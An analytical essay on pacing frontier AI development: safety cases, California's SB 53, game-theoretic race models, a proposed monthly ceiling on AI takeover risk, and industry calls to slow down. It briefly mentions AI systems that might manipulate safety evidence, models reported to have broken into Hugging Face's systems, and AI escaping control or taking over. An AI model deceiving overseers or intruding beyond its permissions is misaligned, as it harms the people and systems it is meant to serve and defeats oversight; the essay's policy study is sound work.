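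When AI does much of the safety research, a developer's evidence about a system might come partly from the same kind of system. Anthropic recommends that developers at this stage consider whether their AI systems could have manipulated key evidence.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level and make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This is candid, but it means that training continues based on arguments that the developer itself considers less rigorous than those for an aircraft.

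A safety case also needs an outside reviewer who examines it closely and can reject it, which Boeing's analysis of MCAS lacked in practice. Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. The experts publish their opinion, usually within 30 days of receiving the report, but have no veto.

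### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to TensorFeed, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The European Union regulates the most powerful models under its AI Act, and companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that also calls for a framework.

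These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules, but leave it a lot of freedom in choosing them. The California act sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and no point at which a company must stop training. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic could therefore have made its February 2026 revision under the act, provided it explained the change. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies that Nolan reports are preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

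Companies can also keep the legal document separate from the voluntary one. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Californian and European rules. In it, the company explains that its voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and covers practices that go beyond the law. This separation lets the company experiment with stricter rules without making each one a legal liability, but it also lets the company drop them just as freely.

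OpenAI has since asked for more binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to support state laws until it does. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used export-control rules rather than safety requirements when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of the model's public release. The department cited national security.

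## A shared limit on risk for competing AI companies

Suppose two AI companies each use a safeguard that costs money and slows down their products. The table gives their yearly profits in arbitrary units, with the first company's profit listed first.

| | Second company keeps the safeguard | Second company drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps the safeguard | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| First company drops it | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

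Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to keep or drop a safeguard. If both keep it, each earns 6, and if both drop it, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that company earns 8 and the other earns 1. Each company earns 2 more by dropping its safeguard, whatever the other does, so both drop theirs and earn 3, although both would rather have 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 2 for dropping the safeguard would make each company better off keeping it, whatever the other does.

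The penalty has to be larger if companies can hide what they do. A regulator that catches one offender in four must set a fine above 8 for the expected penalty to exceed 2. By that standard, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation can only deter companies from dropping very cheap safeguards.

Companies that compete year after year can also punish each other. Suppose each keeps its safeguard until the other drops one, and then drops its own for good. The company that drops its safeguard first gains 2 this year and loses 3 in every later year. Keeping the safeguard is worthwhile if the company values next year's profit at least 40 per cent as much as this year's. If the rival takes an extra year to notice, the threshold rises to 63 per cent, so secrecy makes cooperation harder even without a regulator.

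The table also leaves out the damage that a disaster would do to both companies. Suppose one missing safeguard costs each company 3 in expected losses, and two missing safeguards cost each company 4. If its rival keeps its safeguard, a company earns 6 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping it. If its rival drops its safeguard, the company loses 2 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. Each company therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and the problem is to make each confident enough that the other will keep its safeguard.

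In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, because it raises several risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The table shows how this can happen. If a reckless rival already exposes everyone to an expected loss of L, and a second reckless company adds nothing to it, the second company gets 3 − L by dropping its safeguard and 1 − L by keeping it. Dropping the safeguard is better by 2, whatever the size of L. Whether fear of disaster restrains a company therefore depends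 on how much risk the company itself adds.

### How many teams, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its own s is the probability that its AI works, and 1 − s is the probability that the AI causes a disaster.

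A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Cutting caution by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team then also causes a disaster slightly more often in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

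s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a caution level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The next table shows the model's results for two and five teams, again with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
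|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

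Surprisingly, risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When everyone knows, the leading team cuts its caution until the runner-up no longer gains by being even less cautious. At e = 1, a leader whose capability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.3 chooses a caution of only 0.3. Taken alone, this result would be an argument against letting outsiders publish what each company's models can do.

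The teams in this model, however, choose their level of caution once and cannot react to each other. In more recent models companies can react, and information then tends to help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each further step raises a company's profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If another month of work would permanently raise profits by 3 per cent but carries a 4 per cent chance of ending them, a company prefers to stop, provided its rival does too.

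If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes far beyond the point where the two rates match. If detection is slow, both may race until there is a disaster. The same can happen at any speed of detection if each is convinced its rival will never stop. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

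Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows companies to pause and resume. It assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed and that there is a risk of disaster only while the most capable model is ahead of that research. Suppose that racing raises both companies' profits by 6 per cent a month and that safety research moves at half the speed of a race. Slowing down to match it then lowers monthly profit growth by 3 percentage points. If racing carries a constant risk of more than about 3 per cent a month, both companies do better by slowing down together. But racing can remain stable unless the risk is higher still, because neither company wants to slow down alone.

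Hidden progress makes slowing down harder in this model too. The longer a company can keep a new AI system internal, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

In both models, a company counts a disaster only as the loss of its own profits. A 3 per cent monthly risk of disaster is barely enough to make two such companies consider slowing down, but almost everyone else exposed to it would find it intolerable. Better information could help companies keep to a limit, but they would probably choose one that is much too high for the public.

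### One per cent a month

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government set a risk ceiling. This would cap the probability of catastrophe that a developer may cause in a given period. In its example, each company must keep the existential risk it creates below 1 per cent a month. The main danger is an irreversible takeover by AI.

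Several independent assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees have. Each would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a specific future period, and the regulator would take a weighted average, with the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because some mistakes are irreversible. A company near the limit could slow down, withdraw a suspicious model, or switch to a safer but less efficient design.

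The figure of 1 per cent comes from a worked example in which full automation of coding starts a period of rapid progress. Progress at full speed takes 18 months to reach AI that beats top experts at almost everything, and the chance of a takeover in that period is 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project thinks that with the cap in place, the US could reduce this chance to about 40 per cent and still stay ahead of China. If three companies each incur a 1 per cent risk a month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42 per cent, close to that target.

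A monthly cap does not limit the total, though. If the same three companies took 30 months and used their full allowance throughout, the total risk would be about 60 per cent. A fourth company would raise it further. Concorde's engineers divided the total allowed risk of a crash among a hundred possible failures. A shared limit would likewise have to start with a total and divide it among the companies and the months.

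The cap is also very high, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges by comparing it with the FAA's limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour. One per cent a month is about 14,000 times that rate. If three companies operated at the cap, the chance of a takeover would be about 30 per cent a year. Even if only one takeover in ten killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of death from a takeover would be about 3 per cent, or 300 times HSE's limit for members of the public. The case for the cap is that the alternative may be worse, and it doesn't depend on the remaining risk being acceptable.

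No one could check the estimates against experience, either. A company at the cap of 1 per cent a month would have an 89 per cent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. If its true risk were 3 per cent a month, it would still have a 69 per cent chance. Ruling out a risk above 1 per cent a month would take about 300 months without a catastrophe, or 25 years for one company, by the calculation used for driverless cars.

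The assessors' judgment therefore largely determines whether a company passes. For example, if three assessors put a company's risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 3 per cent, the plain average is 1.2 per cent and the company fails. If the most pessimistic assessor has half the weight of each of the others, the average is 0.9 per cent and the company passes. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby over the weights and the choice of assessors. The AI Futures Project expects such pressure and warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes.

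For these reasons, it would begin with cruder rules. One would temporarily pause improvements to the most capable models. Another would require companies to use, say, 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. They would have to publish the results of the safety research, so a company that passed off ordinary research as safety work would be giving it to its competitors. A third would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old.

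Auditors can check computing shares much more easily than they can estimate the chance of a takeover. But fixed shares cause most of the delay early on, when models are less dangerous, while a risk ceiling would slow companies most near the end. The ceiling is the better rule if assessors are competent and independent. Otherwise, cruder rules such as fixed shares are safer.

The ceiling would not be a strict floor constraint either, because it could change. The AI Futures Project suggests setting it at a level the US could achieve alone, tightening it if China adopted similar rules and perhaps relaxing it if China sped up. This flexibility resembles the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model. A government would make the decision instead of a company with money at stake, but people would still lose protection when competition increased.

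### Keeping under the ceiling without falling too far behind

A regulator might want to promise both that the risk will stay below a ceiling and that safety work will not delay AI so long that a foreign rival takes the lead. The economist Li Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which reduces the danger of every later model:

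hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe arrives per month. Adding about 0.69 to S halves it.

The main example takes most of its figures from the AI Futures Project. Development lasts 18 months at full speed, and a rival would need about 12 months to catch up, so the developer has 30 months at most. The ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 0.016 each. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.

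Safety research must therefore reduce the hazard by a factor of roughly 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If all computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17 months, which is within the 30-month limit. But if safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the reduction would take more than 30 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

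This is only a minimum requirement, because a developer that does only safety research never builds the final model. Gan therefore tests a policy called learn-then-replay. The developer puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed, a year late.

The repeat takes a small share of the developer's computing power because that power keeps growing. In the example it doubles every six months, so after a year the developer has four times as much. The research that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. However, advancing to the final model at full speed is as dangerous as running it, so the developer must halve the risk one more time, or about 6.8 times in all. It achieves 2.8 of these halvings in the first year and 4 during development. Under this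 policy, the developer keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it guarantee both promises? | Loss of five-year customer value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No, under any rule | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75 per cent assumes a productivity of 1. At that productivity, the policy would leave a 2 per cent risk.

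Customers would also feel the loss more than the 13 per cent figure suggests, because they would receive nothing for 30 months and so lose all of the first two years' value. The loss over five years is modest because service is much more valuable after the wait. No company could easily survive 30 months without revenue, so somebody would have to pay for its computing power.

If the regulator can rule out a productivity below 1, a much milder policy works. The developer spends 7.5 months on safety, then gives customers about 39 per cent of its computing power during development. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of five-year value, but they still lose about half of the value of the first two years. This policy leaves a risk of 8 per cent even at a productivity of 1, because it reduces risk only as far below the ceiling as it must.

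The timing of a pause matters because, at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A pause at the start gives safety research time to work before the dangerous models exist, while a late pause mostly prolongs the use of a model that is already dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety would raise the risk of catastrophe, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. The increase is 5.4 percentage points in Gan's version of the rule, which reserves 25 per cent of computing power for safety and leaves 7.7 per cent for research on more capable models.

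A risk ceiling and a fixed computing share therefore fail in different ways. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, a developer that keeps to the ceiling falls 25 months behind schedule, and its rival needs only 12 to catch up. With a fixed share, the developer would finish on time but at a higher risk.

These percentages rest on judgments and assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent, the 12 months and the number of companies are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The project also judges that a cap could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would have that effect, and derives the productivity of safety research from it. The growth of computing power and the returns to extra safety research are illustrative assumptions. Gan also chose the ceiling so that a simpler policy would use exactly the 12 months of permitted delay,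 so the result that the ceiling can be met in time follows from that choice.

Other forecasters put the risk far lower. Gan cites a group that estimated a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. The productivity thresholds stay the same at these lower risks, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The thresholds depend more on whether old safety research still works on new models. If half of that research becomes useless as models improve, learn-then-replay needs a productivity above 1.

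The model represents the rival only by the 12-month limit. A real rival might speed up, steal the leading AI model or cause a catastrophe of its own. If the rival added an independent risk of 20 per cent, the total would rise from the developer's 8 per cent to about 26 per cent. The model also assumes that the developer obeys the rule, that assessors can measure the hazard and that the danger ends when development ends. Its most useful result is the condition on productivity, because a regulator can use it to decide what evidence to collect before promising anything.

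### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, the leaders of several competing companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He also argued that an extra year or two would now be useful because current models are good enough for researchers to learn from, unlike those available when people called for a pause in 2023.

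Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states such as China.

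Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also supported slowing down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. For the international step, Amodei described several possible agreements. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

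Evaluators with inside access could make the other steps easier. In the opening game, they would raise the chance of catching a company that drops its safeguard, so a smaller penalty would be enough. They would also leave a company less time to build a hidden lead. But access alone doesn't limit risk, and a company can still ignore what its evaluators find.

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI improves itself and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

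Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about this voluntary wait. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a future in which six more generations of models lead to dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, at least as long as the delay in Gan's example.

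The opening game predicts the gap between the two figures. A company can bear a small sacrifice alone but will make a large one only if its rivals must do the same. Häggström is right that 14 days offers little protection, though it lets Anthropic find out how such a rule works in practice.

### When an agreement on safety looks like a cartel

Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors that restrain competition, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks much like one. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

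Gan's figures show that customers have something to lose from a slowdown, so they might have some reason to object if companies arranged one among themselves. But fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from discussing a danger they all face.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Guidance from regulators on which talks are lawful could be a sensible middle course for companies that want to share test methods or incident reports. An agreement on how fast to develop models is different, because companies could use the same meetings to protect their profits.

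A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Amodei's proposals for legislation therefore have a better legal basis than private coordination, but they need political support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

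### Who gains from common rules

The media scholar Dave Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that common rules may protect the companies already ahead. He grants that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. On this view, the industry should not police itself, least of all under the guidance of its current leader.

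The objection is strongest against rules with a high fixed cost. A permanent team of assessors might cost $20 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could easily pay but a small one could not. Freezing everyone's progress would also preserve the leader's advantage. A risk ceiling can avoid both problems, because a small company with a weaker model usually poses less danger and could stay below the ceiling without slowing down.

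In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research, while the follower keeps developing at full speed and may catch up. A law could have a similar effect by limiting only the most capable models. Rivals would then have more reason than the leader to support the law, so the leader's willingness to accept it would be a fair test of its motives.

### Rivals abroad and the cost of waiting

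A limit set by American law would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. A domestic limit can therefore provide at most a year of extra time, whereas an international agreement might provide decades.

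The AI Futures Project still favours starting with a slowdown in the US. China may want to slow down too, and the US could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead. Racing ahead also achieves little if a rival can steal the result, and American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined state. Slowing down while improving security might lengthen the lead. These are reasonable arguments for a short delay, but not for a strict ceiling that applies for as long as safety research takes, since the year may run out before the research is done.

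Amodei thinks even rival states could agree on a modest speed limit, as the US and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. A country gives up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" if its rival does the same. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing, so such a limit would first need better verification methods.

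Delay also causes deaths if AI leads to new treatments. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The case against waiting for better driverless cars depended on each car already being safer than the driver it replaced. Nobody can assume this about an AI that might escape human control, so the benefits of starting early have to be weighed against the risk.

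A rough calculation shows where people's judgments will differ. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next N years, and a catastrophe would end them all. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1/N. With 50 years of benefits at stake, the delay must reduce the risk by more than about 2 percentage points. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a fall from 75 to 40 per cent is well above that threshold.

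If the risk at full speed is only 5 per cent, the same proportional cut in the hazard lowers it to about 2 per cent. That 3-point fall still justifies a year's delay for someone who counts 50 years of benefits, but someone who counts only 20 would need a fall of 5 points. An old or seriously ill person who thinks only of their own lifetime could therefore reasonably oppose a delay that a young person should want, even if the two agree about every risk.
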